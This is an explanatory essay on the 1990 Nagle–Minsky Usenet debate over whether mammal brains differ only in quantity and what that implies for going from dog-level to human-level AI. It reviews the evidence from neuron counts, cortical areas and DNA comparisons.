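# Do mammal brains differ only in quantity? What the answer implies for the step from dog-level to human-level AI

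## The argument between John Nagle and Marvin Minsky in 1990

On 7 October 1990, the programmer John Nagle and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, disagreed about how much a dog's brain differs from a human one and what the answer would mean for building an intelligent machine. They argued in two short messages, posted about two hours apart on comp.ai.philosophy, a discussion group on Usenet, a system of public message boards that came before web forums.

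The biological half of their disagreement is much older than computers. Mammals as different as mice, dogs and humans have brains made of the same main parts. The human brain may be just a bigger version of this common pattern, or it may also contain something that other mammals lack. If size is the only difference, then once a machine has the abilities of a dog, making it bigger might be enough to reach human-level AI. Otherwise, somebody first has to find out what else the human brain has.

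In *Re: Reasoning Paradigms*, Nagle (1990) took the first view, and Minsky (1990) took the second in a reply under the same subject line. Network engineers knew Nagle for a method he had devised in 1984 to stop computers from clogging networks with tiny packets of data. Minsky taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his book *The Society of Mind* (1986) had described the mind as many simple interacting parts, each mindless by itself. Nagle relied on the authority of Sir John Eccles, an Australian neurophysiologist who shared the 1963 Nobel Prize in medicine for work on the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another.

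The *architecture* of a brain is its set of parts, the kinds of cells in them and the way those cells connect, regardless of how many there are. A *quantitative* difference between two brains is a difference in the amount of something both have, such as nerve cells, while a *qualitative* difference is a part, connection or operation that only one of them has. Doubling a computer's memory chips is a quantitative change, while adding even a tiny circuit that lets the computer put one job aside and come back to it later is a qualitative one. Much of the dispute concerns the *neocortex*, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, which mammals use for perception and planning and humans also use for language.

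### How a dog came into it

The thread was about whether neural networks or hand-written rules offered the better route to AI. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. A rule-based program applies rules written by people. Loren Petrich (1990), who worked on networks at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw more promise in networks because they could learn without people having to work out the rules. One of his networks had learned to estimate the hydrogen in a chip-etching chamber from the spectrum of the gas. He also asked Minsky about the charge that *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert showed the limits of early networks, had set the field back nearly two decades.

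Minsky protested that he had maintained since the early 1960s that most thinking works by matching patterns and drawing analogies, though some in the group mistook him for a champion of rules. In a reply that Petrich (1990) quoted at length, Minsky partly agreed with him. He said that programs limited to compact rules are bad at recognising patterns that depend on many inputs, so they need something like a network beside them. But he argued that networks could not replace the reasoning programs of traditional AI unless designers gave them an architecture for pursuing goals. His example was the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that compared the present situation with the desired one, listed the differences and tried ways of reducing them. Petrich admitted that he found it very hard to imagine a network doing that, and conceded that a network handling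 branching structures would probably need some outside system to manage it.

Minsky also complained that the owner of a trained network has a solution but nothing to think about, only a long list of numbers. He compared this to the way a person's locomotion system learns to walk while the person has no idea how it does so. David Chalmers (1990), a philosopher then at Indiana University, disagreed. He replied that a network on a workstation is far easier to study than a brain, because researchers can probe, damage and rerun the network as often as they like.

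After discussing walking, Minsky granted that networks might make "a pretty good dog". This was limited praise, because the dog represented what learning machinery could do without machinery for reasoning.

### Nagle's argument

Nagle thought even the dog was too generous. He doubted first that walking has to be learned at all, since a horse can stand within an hour of birth and run with the herd within a day. Minsky agreed with most of this: animals are born with nearly the right network, and a tuning process then takes minutes to get close and hours to get good. Nagle's larger point took four sentences, which come apart into these steps:

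1. All mammals have roughly the same brain architecture, and the differences between them are quantitative. Nagle took this from Eccles.
2. Three kinds of evidence point the same way: dissection, DNA distance (how far the genetic sequences of two species differ) and the evolutionary timetable.
3. Therefore anyone who reaches dog-level AI should be almost at human-level AI.
4. But AI in 1990 was not even close.

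Dog-level AI here means a machine that matches a dog's whole range of abilities in moving, perceiving, learning and dealing with others. Human-level AI means one that matches a capable person across nearly all mental work. Nagle gave no figures for any of his three kinds of evidence, and he opened with a condition, "If you believe Sir John Eccles". The timetable presumably matters because evolution needs much longer to redesign an organ than to enlarge one, so a short interval between two species leaves little time for new design.

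The fourth step, which gives the argument its practical importance, is that AI programs of the time were worst at the abilities needed to match a dog. If the first three steps hold, most of the difficulty of human-level AI lies in those abilities. In an essay from the same year, Minsky himself remarked how strange it was that the most advanced systems could compete with human specialists yet fail at things children find easy.

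Nagle used the ant as evidence for the fourth step. Nobody had yet built a machine that could do everything an ant can, but Rodney Brooks and Pattie Maes at MIT had shown that networks could handle some simple problems of locomotion. Nagle thought Beer, Chiel and Sterling at Case Western Reserve University were closer to a complete artificial insect. Their model nerve cells followed the biological data more closely than the usual networks of the day did. Those networks learned by backpropagation, a method that traces each error back from the output and corrects the connections that caused it.

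Nagle returned to the argument four months later, after Gordon Joly, another reader of the group, wrote that he saw a break in the development of intelligence at the appearance of *Homo sapiens*. In *Re: AI - the real problem*, Nagle (1991) answered that too little was known to settle the matter but that opinion in neurobiology favoured quantitative differences, and he referred Joly to the third chapter of Eccles's book on the evolution of the brain. He was more cautious than in the earlier post, writing that reaching the mammals "may", rather than "should", put AI most of the way to human level. But his claim was also bolder, because he lowered the starting point from the dog to mammals in general, which would include shrews.

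Nagle's other bold addition was to infer that intelligence beyond the human level might be possible with a similar architecture and more hardware. This is a claim about *scaling*, making a brain or a model larger while keeping its design the same. It follows fairly naturally from the first step, because if quantity alone took mammals from the dog's abilities to the human's, there is no obvious reason for the limit to be the amount of brain humans have. But it also assumes that the gains from size continue past the human point, which a comparison of humans with less able mammals cannot establish.

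### Minsky's reply

Minsky's answer began "Probably not". He expected researchers to find a few small but "qualitatively critical" differences between humans and other mammals, and suggested looking at how brains organise short-term memories and maintain small trees of subgoals.

Psychologists now usually call short-term memory in this sense *working memory*, the small store that holds items in mind while a person or animal uses them. A person has to keep a tree of subgoals in mind when, for example, the medicine is in a locked cabinet, the key is in a coat and the coat is in the car. They go to the car to get the key, and they need the key to open the cabinet. If they forget the other goals on the way, they won't know what to do when they reach the car.

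Minsky explained his view most fully in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). He thought networks showed promise for imitating what people admire in "lower animals", such as recognising patterns and retrieving knowledge. He found them much weaker at reasoning towards goals, working out the structure of sentences and analysing causes, and he traced the weakness to memory. To solve a hard problem, a system has to try an alternative, explore the options inside it, compare the results and then return to where it started without losing what it found. A uniform network uses the same units for every stage, so the second stage overwrites the first. Ordinary computer programs avoid this with a stack, which is a pile of saved states. The program adds a state when it starts a subtask and takes it back when the subtask ends. Minsky thought a similar store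 might easily fix the problem in networks too.

He also wrote of a small but critical change on what he called the management level. This is the level of control, the processes that select goals, track subgoals and direct attention. In the essay he argued that a brain full of specialised parts needs managers, because the parts develop their own internal codes and cannot follow one another's workings. The managers cannot follow those workings in detail either, so they have to rely on summaries of what each part seems to be doing. He was willing to bet that many of the brain's organs exist largely to regulate others and prevent faults like fixation on the wrong goal or an inability to concentrate.

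Minsky wrote that Eccles was "surely right" to say the huge human forebrain does not look very different from earlier, smaller ones, but he expected Eccles to be wrong at some small functional scale. He thought anatomists would go on calling such differences small, and joked that "10 is almost 11, and 11 is almost 12, etc." Each forebrain resembles the one before it, just as each number is close to the next, but many small differences can add up to a large one.

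Minsky ends his reply by suggesting that something probably happened 5 million years ago that made all the additional machinery useful "instead of a handicap". That was roughly when biologists of the time thought the human and chimpanzee lines split. Extra brain tissue can be a handicap because it uses a lot of energy. The essay adds an engineering reason to doubt that a larger brain works better, because uniform networks that spread their knowledge over many weak connections should begin to fail on larger-scale problems unless something compensates. This directly challenges Nagle's 1991 idea that more hardware brings more ability, since Minsky thought it does so only once control has improved enough to use it. But Minsky allowed that the size at which such networks break down might be quite large enough for practical purposes.

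The date of 5 million years ago is hard to reconcile with another guess in the essay, that symbolic systems evolved in the *primate* brain over millions of years to supervise its older learning machinery. If that guess is right, monkeys and apes would have a good part of what Minsky was looking for, and the event 5 million years ago would be a late improvement to it. Minsky had no experiments to support either guess, but both were specific enough for others to test, and researchers have since done so in animals and in language models.

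Minsky kept to the general idea, and fifteen years later he had a better example than the one about numbers. In a draft of *The Emotion Machine* (Minsky, 2005), he discussed Charles Darwin's view that the mental difference between humans and other animals may be "one of degree and not of kind". Minsky suggested that people find the intermediate steps hard to imagine because few thinkers had suspected how much a few small structural changes can add to what a machine can do. His example was Alan Turing's universal machine of 1936. Earlier machines did one thing or a few, but Turing described a machine that reads descriptions of other machines and can then do whatever they do. Every modern computer works on this principle. The example proves that a modest change of design can transform a machine's abilities, but it doesn't settle the biological question of whether anything similar happened in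 the ancestors of humans.

### Four hundred architectures

Within a few days the thread had moved on to what "the same architecture" could mean for a brain. Stanley Friesen had argued that the human brain is by definition a neural network, and therefore proves that neural networks can do what brains do. Minsky called this a dangerous rhetorical trick, in a message that Nagle (1990) quoted on 11 October. He said that "neural network" ordinarily means a fairly uniform structure with one systematic way of learning, whereas the brain consists of at least 400 different architectures, connected according to genetic specifications that seem to involve at least 30,000 genes.

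This makes the first step of Nagle's argument harder to assess. Suppose a dog and a human share 398 of the 400 architectures. An anatomist comparing the brains as a whole would be right to call them the same, and Minsky would be right that the other two architectures could account for everything distinctive about people. But the overlap also supports Nagle, because an engineer who had built a working dog would already have built 398 of the 400, with their connections, and would have reason to think the work was almost finished.

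Nagle accepted that the nervous system has a great deal of hard-wired structure, and he cited wiring diagrams in a textbook by Michael Arbib. The parts that biologists understood looked to him like collections of adaptive controllers, devices that adjust themselves to keep some quantity on target, and nobody had found anything like backpropagation in an animal. He acknowledged that this knowledge came from very simple animals such as slugs, or from the parts of a nervous system closest to the senses and muscles. He could only guess that the higher levels use roughly the same components as the lower ones. This guess is compatible with more of Minsky's position than the tone of the exchange suggests, because a new arrangement of old components would fit both men's views.

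### Three meanings of "close"

Minsky's essay discussed how a machine should judge whether two problems are alike, and he asked, "But 'near' in what sense?" He observed that two armchairs of identical shape are equally good for sitting in but may be quite unlike for other purposes if one is much heavier or costs far more. How similar dogs and people are also depends on the purpose of the comparison, as does how closely a machine resembles either.

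Two brains are close in *anatomy* if their parts, cells and wiring match. According to Nagle, Eccles asserted this of mammals. Two creatures or machines are close in *ability* if they can do about the same things, and neither Nagle nor Minsky claimed that dogs and humans are close in that way. Two AI systems are close in *engineering effort* if someone who has built one can build the other with little further work. Programs are often close in one of these ways but not another. Changing one line can make a useless program useful, and two programs that behave identically may have no code in common.

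Nagle draws a conclusion about engineering effort from the anatomy of mammal brains. His argument is compatible with a very large gap in ability between dogs and humans, provided that more of the same machinery closes it. However, anatomical similarity alone does not show that the engineering step from dog-level to human-level AI is small, and the posts of 1990 and 1991 do not supply the missing support.

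Eccles's claim was about brains, so it applies to AI only if the dog-level machine works the way a dog does. If a robot could herd sheep, learn its name and find its way home, but used methods unlike any mammal's, there would be no particular reason to expect a bigger version to start talking. Programs can also do work that few people can do without having any of a dog's abilities, as in computer algebra, which Petrich considered perhaps the greatest success of traditional AI.

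The argument also assumes that quantity is easy to increase, which was not true in 1990. If every unit in a network connects to every other, ten times as many units means about a hundred times as many connections, and Minsky complained that even well-informed people forgot how much computation such networks need. An engineer who knew exactly what to enlarge might still have waited decades for the hardware.

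Minsky attacked the assumption that differences too slight to impress an anatomist will also be slight for an engineer. His objection is a good one, but it leaves open how much work those differences would require. A missing piece of control might take a generation to discover, because nobody knows what to look for. It might equally be something like a stack, which a programmer can add in an afternoon once told that it is needed. In that case, a team with a dog-level machine would be close to human-level AI, as Nagle had said, though making the machine bigger would not have shown them what was missing.

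## Eccles's claim and the anatomy behind it

The claim that mammal brains differ only in quantity entered the debate as Nagle's one-sentence summary of Eccles, not as a quotation. Nagle named the passage he was summarising, section 3.1 of *Evolution of the Brain: Creation of the Self*, only in his message of February 1991. The rest of the book is about what makes humans unique, and Nagle did not use Eccles's conclusion about that.

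### What Eccles thought humans had

In *Evolution of the Brain*, Eccles (1989) traced the human line from upright walking to the first signs of spirituality and linked these developments to the growth of the brain. Nagle cited the chapter "Evolution of hominid brain: bipedality; agility". "Hominid" then meant humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the apes, so the natural comparison in that chapter is with apes. In the opening chapter, Eccles stressed that ape and human chromosomes match almost band for band, except that two pairs have fused in humans. Dogs are much more distant relatives of humans, and Nagle's reference does not establish how far Eccles meant the likeness to extend.

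Eccles thought that humans differ from dogs in more than the amount of brain they have. He conjectured that language began with *Homo habilis*, an early human species with a greatly enlarged brain, and he connected self-consciousness with newly developing areas of the neocortex. The conjecture about language fits Nagle's view well because it links a new ability to a bigger brain, but the claim about new cortical areas fits less well because a dog might lack those areas altogether.

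Eccles was also a dualist who believed that mind and brain are separate things that act on each other. He wrote in the 1989 book that "each Soul is a new Divine creation which is implanted into the growing foetus" (quoted in Pratt's *John Eccles on Mind and Brain*, an article for a theosophical magazine). He accepted that dogs, cats, horses and monkeys are conscious and feel pain, but he believed that only humans have self-consciousness, which he called "a miracle beyond Darwinian evolution" in a later book.

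Eccles also had a theory about where mind and brain meet, which he set out in *Evolution of consciousness* (1992). Pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex, each send a long branch up towards the surface. About 100 of these branches form a bundle, which receives hundreds of thousands of excitatory synapses. Eccles called the bundle a dendron and proposed that quantum physics links each dendron to one "psychon", a unit of mental life. The theory is strange, but it agrees with the anatomical half of Nagle's summary. Mammals in general have dendrons in their neocortex, so a dog also has the structure where Eccles thought mind and brain meet.

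"Quantitative, not qualitative" is therefore probably a fair summary of Eccles's view of brain tissue, but a poor summary of his view of people. He would have had no reason to accept Nagle's third step, because in his view a larger dog brain would still lack a human soul. Nagle could accept the anatomy and reject the soul, as most biologists would. But Eccles could accept that the brains are alike because he had the soul to explain why the minds are so different. Anyone who rejects the soul has to explain the whole difference by the brain, either by its size or by the sort of small functional change that Minsky expected anatomists to overlook.

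Eccles was also less committed to slow enlargement than Nagle's appeal to the evolutionary timetable might suggest. His opening chapter discusses at length punctuated equilibrium, Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould's theory that new species arise quickly in small isolated populations. He added that a change in the timing of regulatory genes may greatly alter an animal's body.

### What dissection can find

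Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) set off a search for the biological traits that separate people from apes. Mahon (2024) writes in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* that most scientists of the later 19th century took brain size as a good indicator of intelligence. Brain size turned out to be a bad indicator, since a gorilla and an ox both have brains of about 500 grams.

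The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal instead attributed human intelligence to the abundance and complexity of association fibres, which connect one part of the cortex with another, as Triarhou (2017) recounts in *The Comparative Neurology of Neocortical Gyration and the Quest for Functional Specialization*. He thought that elephants, whales, oxen and horses have large brains but relatively few of the cells that send out such fibres. On this view, humans still differ mostly in quantity, but in the quantity of connections, which can't be determined from a brain's weight.

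Dissection partly supports Nagle. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) states that almost all the brain structures and cell types found in mice are also present in primates, but the review also reports growing evidence of substantial differences between species. Mammals share a six-layered neocortex, whereas reptiles have a simpler cortex with three layers. The most conspicuous difference among mammals is how much neocortex they have. Mahon puts it at 20–48% of the brain in small mammals such as shrews and mice, 70–73% in chimpanzees and 75–84% in humans.

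The parts also tend to grow together. Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001), in *Developmental structure in brain evolution*, compared the sizes of 11 brain structures across 131 mammal species. For nine of them, the way the structures vary together mattered more than body size or the species' mammal group. We would expect this if evolution mostly enlarges the whole brain according to a common rule. Henneberg (1998), in *Evolution of the Human Brain*, likewise found no major anatomical difference between ape and human brains apart from size. He also noted that the brain of the human line has roughly tripled since the Pliocene, which ended about 2.6 million years ago, and that the horse family's brain has tripled too. So tripling a brain does not by itself produce language, though the horse's ancestors may have started with too small a brain.

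But an anatomist dissecting a dead brain can't see how strongly one neuron drives another or what a circuit does with the signals it receives. Dissection shows only the brain's parts and layers and, with the right stain, its cells. Similarly, two telephones of the same model look identical inside even if only one has a chess program. Dissection might well miss Minsky's better short-term store. If that store depended on how long certain cells keep firing after a stimulus has gone, counting cells wouldn't reveal it.

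### Counting the neurons in a strip of cortex

By 1980 the case for a common plan was more precise than a list of shared parts. The American physiologist Vernon Mountcastle had reported in 1957 that vertically stacked neurons in a cat's cortex tend to respond to the same kind of touch. In 1978 he proposed that the neocortex consists of such *columns*, repeated side by side. If he was right, evolution could enlarge a cortex by adding columns, and large and small cortices would differ mainly in how many they had.

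Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) supplied numbers for this idea in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*. They cut brain tissue into slices 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick and stained the cells. In each slice, they counted every neuron with a distinct nucleus in strips 30 micrometres wide. The strips ran from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter, the mass of fibres underneath. They chose the 30-micrometre width partly because it is close to that of the narrowest column physiologists had measured.

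They sampled six areas of cortex in two mice, two rats, two cats, three macaque monkeys and two men who had died in accidents. Two observers counted independently, each taking 20 strips per area in the macaques and 10 in each of the other species. These were the average counts per strip:

| Species | Motor, touch, frontal, temporal and parietal areas | Primary visual cortex (area 17) |
|---|---|---|
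| Mouse | 105–112 | 112 |
| Rat | 104–108 | 108 |
| Cat | 104–114 | 110 |
| Macaque | 109–115 | 268 |
| Human | 102–108 | 259 |

Apart from the primate visual cortex, all 28 averages lie between 102 and 115. A strip of this size covers 0.00075 square millimetres of surface, so 110 neurons per strip is about 147,000 per square millimetre of prepared tissue. Preparation shrank the human brain they tested by 18% in length, so the figure for fresh cortex is around 100,000.

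The cortex grows almost entirely in surface area. The human motor cortex is barely three times as thick as a mouse's, and the extra thickness comes from cells lying further apart. Rockel and colleagues suggested that genes fixed the number of neurons under a given area of surface early in mammalian evolution, and that a larger brain has more copies of the same unit. Earlier work had also found similar proportions of the two main types of neuron in several areas and species.

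Primate visual cortex was the exception, with about two and a half times as many neurons per strip. Rockel and colleagues found the same excess in five more primates, from the bushbaby to the chimpanzee. The tree shrew was intermediate, with about 110 neurons per strip in the part of its visual cortex that serves one eye and 193 in the part that combines both. That suggests a link with binocular vision, but they could only speculate about the reason. The exception matters to the argument between Nagle and Minsky because it shows that evolution can change the number of neurons per strip in one area, in one group of mammals, while leaving the neighbouring areas much as they were.

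Such counts can easily go wrong. The team first counted only 170 neurons per strip in one macaque's visual cortex, instead of about 270, then discovered that its slices were 15 micrometres thick, not 25. The count for the human visual cortex also came out well below that of other primates at first, which looked like a real difference between species. When the team stained the slides again, more deeply, most of the missing neurons appeared. The first staining had probably missed many of the small cells.

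The sample also left out dogs and Broca's area, a part of the human frontal lobe that is important for speech. Rockel and colleagues said Broca's area might be another exception. Harold Brody had earlier found almost twice as many neurons in the superior temporal gyrus, which includes cortex involved in understanding speech, as in most other areas he examined. Rockel and colleagues sampled that gyrus too and found no excess. With two brains per species, their statistical tests could have missed a modest difference between species.

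They accepted that different areas of cortex do different things, and argued that "differences in cytoarchitecture and function reflect differences in connections", cytoarchitecture being the pattern of cells visible under a microscope. Minsky could therefore still be right, because two brains could have the same number of neurons under every square millimetre of cortex and still connect them so differently that only one could hold a plan in mind.

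### The recounts

Critics objected that Rockel and colleagues had taken few samples from few species and had not used modern stereology, sampling rules that prevent bias in estimating the number of cells in tissue. Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the experiment with those rules and confirmed the result.

Six months earlier, *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* (Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay, 2012) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. (Isocortex is another name for neocortex.) The paper used data from Collins and colleagues, who had flattened the whole cortical sheet of several primates, cut it into pieces, broken each piece down into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, and counted the nuclei that came from neurons. In bushbabies and baboons, the number of neurons under a unit of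 surface rose about fivefold from the front of the cortex to the back. The thickness varied only about twofold, because neurons are more crowded at the back. This smaller variation in thickness may be why the large gradient in neuron number had gone unnoticed. Slices from four species of South American monkey also showed density rising towards the back, though in one species the trend was not statistically significant.

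The counting technique probably does not explain the disagreement. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) reports similar totals for the visual cortex of one chimpanzee from two versions of the liquid method, used on the right half of the brain, and stereology, used on the left. This was only one area in one animal, but it suggests that the choice of sites is the better explanation. Half a dozen sites can miss a slope that becomes steep only near the back, and primate visual cortex lies at the top of that slope. The exception Rockel and colleagues recorded might therefore be the far end of a trend. However, a fivefold slope should have produced some difference between their frontal and parietal samples, and they found none. The exception is also wider than they thought, since the neighbouring visual area in primates, V2, has about 1.7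 times as many neurons per square millimetre as many other areas.

This dispute only partly bears on Nagle's argument, because most of it is about whether the areas within one brain are alike. Nagle needs different species to be alike, and the slope is fairly good evidence that they are. Cahalane and colleagues trace it to the way the cortex develops. In every mammal studied, neurons populate the cortex from front to back. In primates the front generally stops producing them earlier, by as much as three weeks for some regions in macaques, so the back has time for more rounds of cell division. Larger brains follow the same schedule over a longer period, so they still share a common plan with smaller ones.

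*Ubiquitous lognormal distribution of neuron densities in mammalian cerebral cortex* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It reports that the neuron densities of cortical areas in mice, humans and several other primates follow a lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly low and a few are very high. Once the densities are adjusted for each species' average and spread, and a few outliers such as the visual cortex of macaques and marmosets are excluded, the curves are statistically indistinguishable. The adjustment removes the differences in density between species, so the finding concerns only the shape of the distribution.

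The number of neurons under a given area of cortex does vary between species. Even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes pigs and antelopes, have about 19,900 under each square millimetre, according to the corrigendum to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. That is between a half and a sixth of the number in primates, and about a fifth of what Rockel and colleagues' counts imply for all mammals. This is still a difference of quantity, but it makes quantity much harder to judge by eye, because equal areas of cortex in a pig and a monkey contain different numbers of neurons. The neurons in a dog's cortex therefore have to be counted.

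Differences inside the columns would weaken Nagle's position more, since a column with different wiring could perform a different operation. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* (2022) reports that later research has not supported the idea of a standard narrow column with a fixed set of cell types and connections. Mountcastle himself had moved away from a strict version of this idea by 2003, when he wrote that different areas combine their inputs with "different intrinsic operations" (quoted by Buxhoeveden in *The Human Brain Evolving*). Mahon, comparing whole species, emphasises how consistent the main cell types, their electrical behaviour and their basic circuits are, especially among marsupials and placental mammals (dogs and humans are both placental). She describes a conserved core to which each species adds adaptations. Nagle and Minsky could both accept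 that description and still disagree about how much the adaptations matter.

### More areas

Mammals also differ in how many areas their cortex has. An area is a patch of cortex with its own pattern of cells, connections and function. *Shaping Diversity Into the Brain's Form and Function* says that early mammals probably had about 20 areas and that humans may have more than 200. Jon Kaas and others have found that larger brains generally have more areas. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior* gives about 40 areas in the mouse, 120 in the marmoset, 140 in the macaque and 180 in humans.

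Most of the increase in that series comes between the mouse and the monkeys. From macaque to human, the cortical surface of one hemisphere grows more than ninefold, from about 105 to 973 square centimetres, while the number of areas rises only from 129 to just over 180. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, the source of these figures, links the slow rise to a theory that the number of areas should grow with the square root of the number of neurons, because long-distance wiring takes a lot of resources. If the number of neurons grows in proportion to surface, the theory predicts about three times as many areas in humans as in macaques, but the actual ratio is about 1.4.

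The totals are somewhat uncertain because they depend on where researchers draw the borders. Rockel and colleagues considered the appearance of the cells a "somewhat subjective" criterion and recommended mapping connections instead. The human figure comes from a partly automated method that combines structure, function and connections, so it is not strictly comparable with an older map drawn from stained cells alone.

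Humans have 180 cortical areas and mice have 40, and some of the human areas have no counterpart in the mouse. The difference is therefore qualitative as well as quantitative, even if every area is ordinary cortex and Rockel and colleagues were right about the number of neurons beneath it. A new area could, for instance, receive summaries from several older ones and send back signals that determine which of them has priority. Minsky's "management" level might consist of little more than this arrangement.

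How new areas arise matters more for Nagle's purposes. If a cortex divides into more areas simply because it has grown, an engineer who copied the growth process would get the new areas without designing them separately, and a quantitative change in the instructions would produce a qualitative difference in the finished brain. But if each area needs its own instructions, somebody has to discover them.

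Sven Ebbesson proposed a version of the automatic account, in which an existing region splits and the resulting regions each lose some of the original connections. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* describes his theory as largely discredited, mainly because it made the loss of connections the chief mechanism. The connectomic paper lists other possible mechanisms, including duplicated genes and interactions between growing connections and an early genetic map of the cortex.

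The marmoset has a small brain with nearly as many areas as a macaque's. But marmosets have shrunk from much larger ancestors and may have inherited areas that first appeared in a bigger brain, so they may not count against automatic division. Researchers have to look at the genes that build the cortex to find out whether a new area requires new instructions.

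## DNA distance and the effects of small genetic changes

When Nagle cited DNA distance in 1990, nobody had yet read the full set of DNA, or *genome*, of any animal, so biologists had to estimate the distance between two species indirectly. Their estimates for humans and chimpanzees have held up well, but the methods were much less useful for dogs. The two biologists who made the human–chimpanzee figure famous drew a conclusion from it that supports Minsky's view at least as well as Nagle's.

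### Measuring distance by melting DNA

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a long string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. An A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G. In *DNA hybridization*, biologists heat the DNA of two species until the strands separate, mix them, and let them cool so that strands from one species pair with similar strands from the other. Then they heat the mixture again. Mismatched letters weaken the bond, so hybrid DNA comes apart at a lower temperature than the DNA of a single species. *Calibration of the Change in Thermal Stability of DNA Duplexes and Degree of Base Pair Mismatch* describes this drop in temperature as roughly linear in the share of mismatched letters. A common rule of thumb was that each 1% of mismatched letters lowers the temperature by one degree Celsius. Human–chimpanzee hybrids come apart at about one degree lower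 than human DNA, which implies a difference of about 1%.

Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson's *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* (1975) combined this kind of evidence with comparisons of proteins, the molecules that most well-studied genes encode. Every method gave much the same answer, which The Scientist's *Evolutionists present their 1.3% solution* reports as a genetic similarity of 98.7%.

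In DNA hybridization, a strand may pair with the wrong gene, because many genes belong to families of similar copies. Marks estimates in *DNA hybridization in the apes* that correct pairings have an advantage of about 10 to 1 when biologists compare humans with gorillas, 4 to 1 with macaques, and 2 to 1 or less with lemurs. Dogs are more distant from humans than lemurs are, so a melting temperature for human–dog hybrids would mean very little. If Nagle had a figure for dogs in mind, it probably came from individual proteins.

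Marks, an anthropologist, also took part in a dispute over the best-known hybridization work of the 1980s. Charles Sibley and Jon Ahlquist had concluded that chimpanzees are closer to humans than to gorillas. Marks and two others discovered that the pair had altered many of their measurements without reporting it. Sibley and Ahlquist conceded in 1990 that the unaltered data would almost certainly have led them to a three-way tie between humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. Later sequencing confirmed that chimpanzees are closer to humans, and the disputed differences were too small to affect the estimate of roughly 1%.

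### What the 1.2% counts

The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005) made a direct comparison in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*. It lined up about 2.4 billion letters of DNA from Clint, a captive male chimpanzee, with human DNA and found a different letter at 1.23% of positions, or about one in 81. Over the whole genome of about 3 billion letters, that comes to about 35 million differences.

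Between 14% and 22% of these differences are at places where humans or chimpanzees vary among themselves, which leaves a fixed difference between the species of about 1.06% or less. Most of the rest reflect *genetic drift*, in which a mutation that has no effect, or does very slight harm, spreads through a population by chance. The consortium expected only a minority of the differences to affect how the two species look and behave, and had little ability to tell which ones.

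Proteins differ even less than the total suggests. About 29% of matched proteins are identical in humans and chimpanzees. The typical protein differs by two amino acids, the links in its chain, with one change in each lineage. *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced when considering human population*, a 2025 analysis, finds that some apparent differences disappear once researchers count the variants living people carry.

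However, the 1.23% covers only single-letter differences in stretches of DNA that researchers can match up. It excludes about five million places where one species has gained or lost a piece of DNA. Roy Britten, who helped develop the hybridization method, lowered his estimate of the similarity from 98.5% to 95% when he took account of such gaps, according to Caltech's *Humans and chimps have 95 percent DNA compatibility, not 98.5 percent*. Some stretches of DNA have also duplicated in only one of the two species. *The Evolution of Mammalian Gene Families* puts these at 2.7% or more of the genome, over twice the single-letter difference.

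The early genomes were least reliable in these duplicated regions, because near-identical copies are hard to tell apart and put in order. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (*Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, 2025) largely solved the problem with machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. They sequenced six ape species and read 215 of the 290 chromosomes from end to end without a gap. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either could not be lined up with another ape's or did not match it one to one.

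| What researchers count | Difference |
|---|---|
| Single letters in matched DNA, human and chimpanzee | 1.23% |
| The same, without variation inside each species | 1.06% or less |
| Single letters plus gaps, human and chimpanzee (Britten) | about 5% |
| DNA duplicated in only one of the two species | at least 2.7% |
| DNA without a simple one-to-one match, among apes | 12.5–27.3% |

Part of the last figure reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. Much of the rest consists of repeats around the middles and ends of chromosomes, which change quickly and contain few genes. Subtracting the figure from 100 therefore doesn't show that humans and chimpanzees are less alike than people had thought. The number of protein-coding genes is similar in all the apes, and over 99% of human genes have a counterpart in the other species. But Yoo and colleagues also found gene-rich duplications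 in the regions that differ most. In each ape, just over a thousand genes appear to have arisen, duplicated or disappeared compared with humans. Some of the new human genes that the familiar percentage leaves out, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, affect the growing cortex.

### Dogs and humans

There is no equally simple percentage for dogs, since much of their DNA no longer has a clear match in ours. Lindblad-Toh, Wade and colleagues (2005), in *Genome sequence, comparative analysis and haplotype structure of the domestic dog*, sequenced the genome of a female boxer and compared it with those of humans, mice and rats. About 94% of the dog genome lies in regions where the same genes are found near each other in all four species. About 5.3% of the human genome consists of sequences that natural selection has protected from change in both humans and dogs, presumably because they do something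 useful. Nearly all of these sequences lie in regions that mice have also kept, so they appear to be a set of functional sequences common to mammals.

*PAX6*, a gene that helps build the eyes and the brain, is an example. *Cloning and characterization of canine PAX6 and evaluation as a candidate gene* reports that the coding sequence is 1,311 letters long in both dogs and humans and 97.3% identical. About 35 letters therefore differ, but the proteins are 99.8% identical, a difference of one amino acid. Most of the DNA changes replace one code for an amino acid with another code for the same amino acid.

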